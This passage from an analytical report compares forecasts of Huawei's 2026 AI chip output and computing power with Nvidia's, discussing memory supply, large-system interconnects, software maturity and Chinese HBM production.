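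The 879,000 AI chips that the US government has approved for China would nearly match Huawei's output for the year in computing power if they were all H200s, which do about as much arithmetic as an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of the country's total computing power, both roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

### Other forecasts

Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic than Epoch AI about Huawei's prospects in 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and thought that Ascend production would fall well below the 805,000 of 2025. Their estimate for Chinese HBM was, if anything, slightly too high. They missed the 950PR, though. They had dismissed chips with slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models, but Huawei found a use for them in prefill.

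McGuire compares the two companies' published roadmaps and assumes median and high cases for the number of Huawei chips, without modeling memory.

| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | under 4% |

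The forecasts agree closely on the share, but they aren't fully independent, because both use the same roadmaps and put Nvidia's 2025 production at about 4.5 million chips. McGuire was also arguing against the decision to sell H200s to China, and a low figure for Huawei supported that argument. Still, the high case is deliberately based on twice as many chips as the median, and the share reaches only 4%.

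### Does the model underrate Huawei?

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance. Much of the disagreement about Huawei is over how much of that performance its customers get in practice.

#### Large systems

Huawei's defenders point to the large systems it builds from many chips. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably ahead in linking them together. Epoch AI agrees that this may be where Huawei is most competitive. Large systems suit weak chips because they can spread a mixture-of-experts model over many chips, so each chip holds less of the model.

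But communication between chips can be slower in a larger system. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's 8,192-chip system has layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in all. Chips that are far apart share connections that can get congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how badly. More importantly for total computing power, a larger system doesn't increase Huawei's memory supply. It can only help Huawei get closer to the rated performance of the chips it has. Even if Huawei's customers got twice the fraction of rated performance that Nvidia's did, which would be remarkable, Huawei's effective share in 2026 would still be under 8%.

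#### Software

Software could matter more. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is a good reason to distrust comparisons based only on hardware specifications.

At present this probably works against Huawei. Its software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek gave up on training its R2 model on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, below the 76% that Cottier and Bye use. But Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to improve CANN.

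There are signs that they are doing so. In December 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its M4 model runs on the Ascend 950DT at 1,589 tokens a second per chip, matching rival models on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The model saves HBM by moving KV cache to solid-state drives, presumably the parts that the chip doesn't need at every step.

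This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the chip. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's chip, so if both were reading memory at full speed, M4 could keep up only by reading about half as much data per token. Reading less per token is good engineering, and it lets a Chinese company serve more users with the HBM it has. But M4 might also run faster on a GB300, a point Epoch AI makes about such advances in general.

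#### Chinese memory

CXMT could also grow faster than the model assumes. SemiAnalysis expects it to have capacity for 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and to use 100,000 of them for HBM. If the Chinese government made it use half of its capacity for HBM, Huawei's output from Chinese memory could rise to about two and a half times as much, or 2.5% of Nvidia's. A higher yield than Epoch AI assumes would raise it further.

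However, the forecast of 100,000 already allows for political pressure, and ordinary DRAM is still a better business for CXMT than HBM. Wang and colleagues note that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and that the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing did not mention an HBM project.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about speed. They expect Huawei and CXMT to close the bandwidth gap with custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard. If that completely removed Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth per GB, Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2028 would be 11 times Huawei's rather than 32 times, because Nvidia would still have 11 times as much memory.
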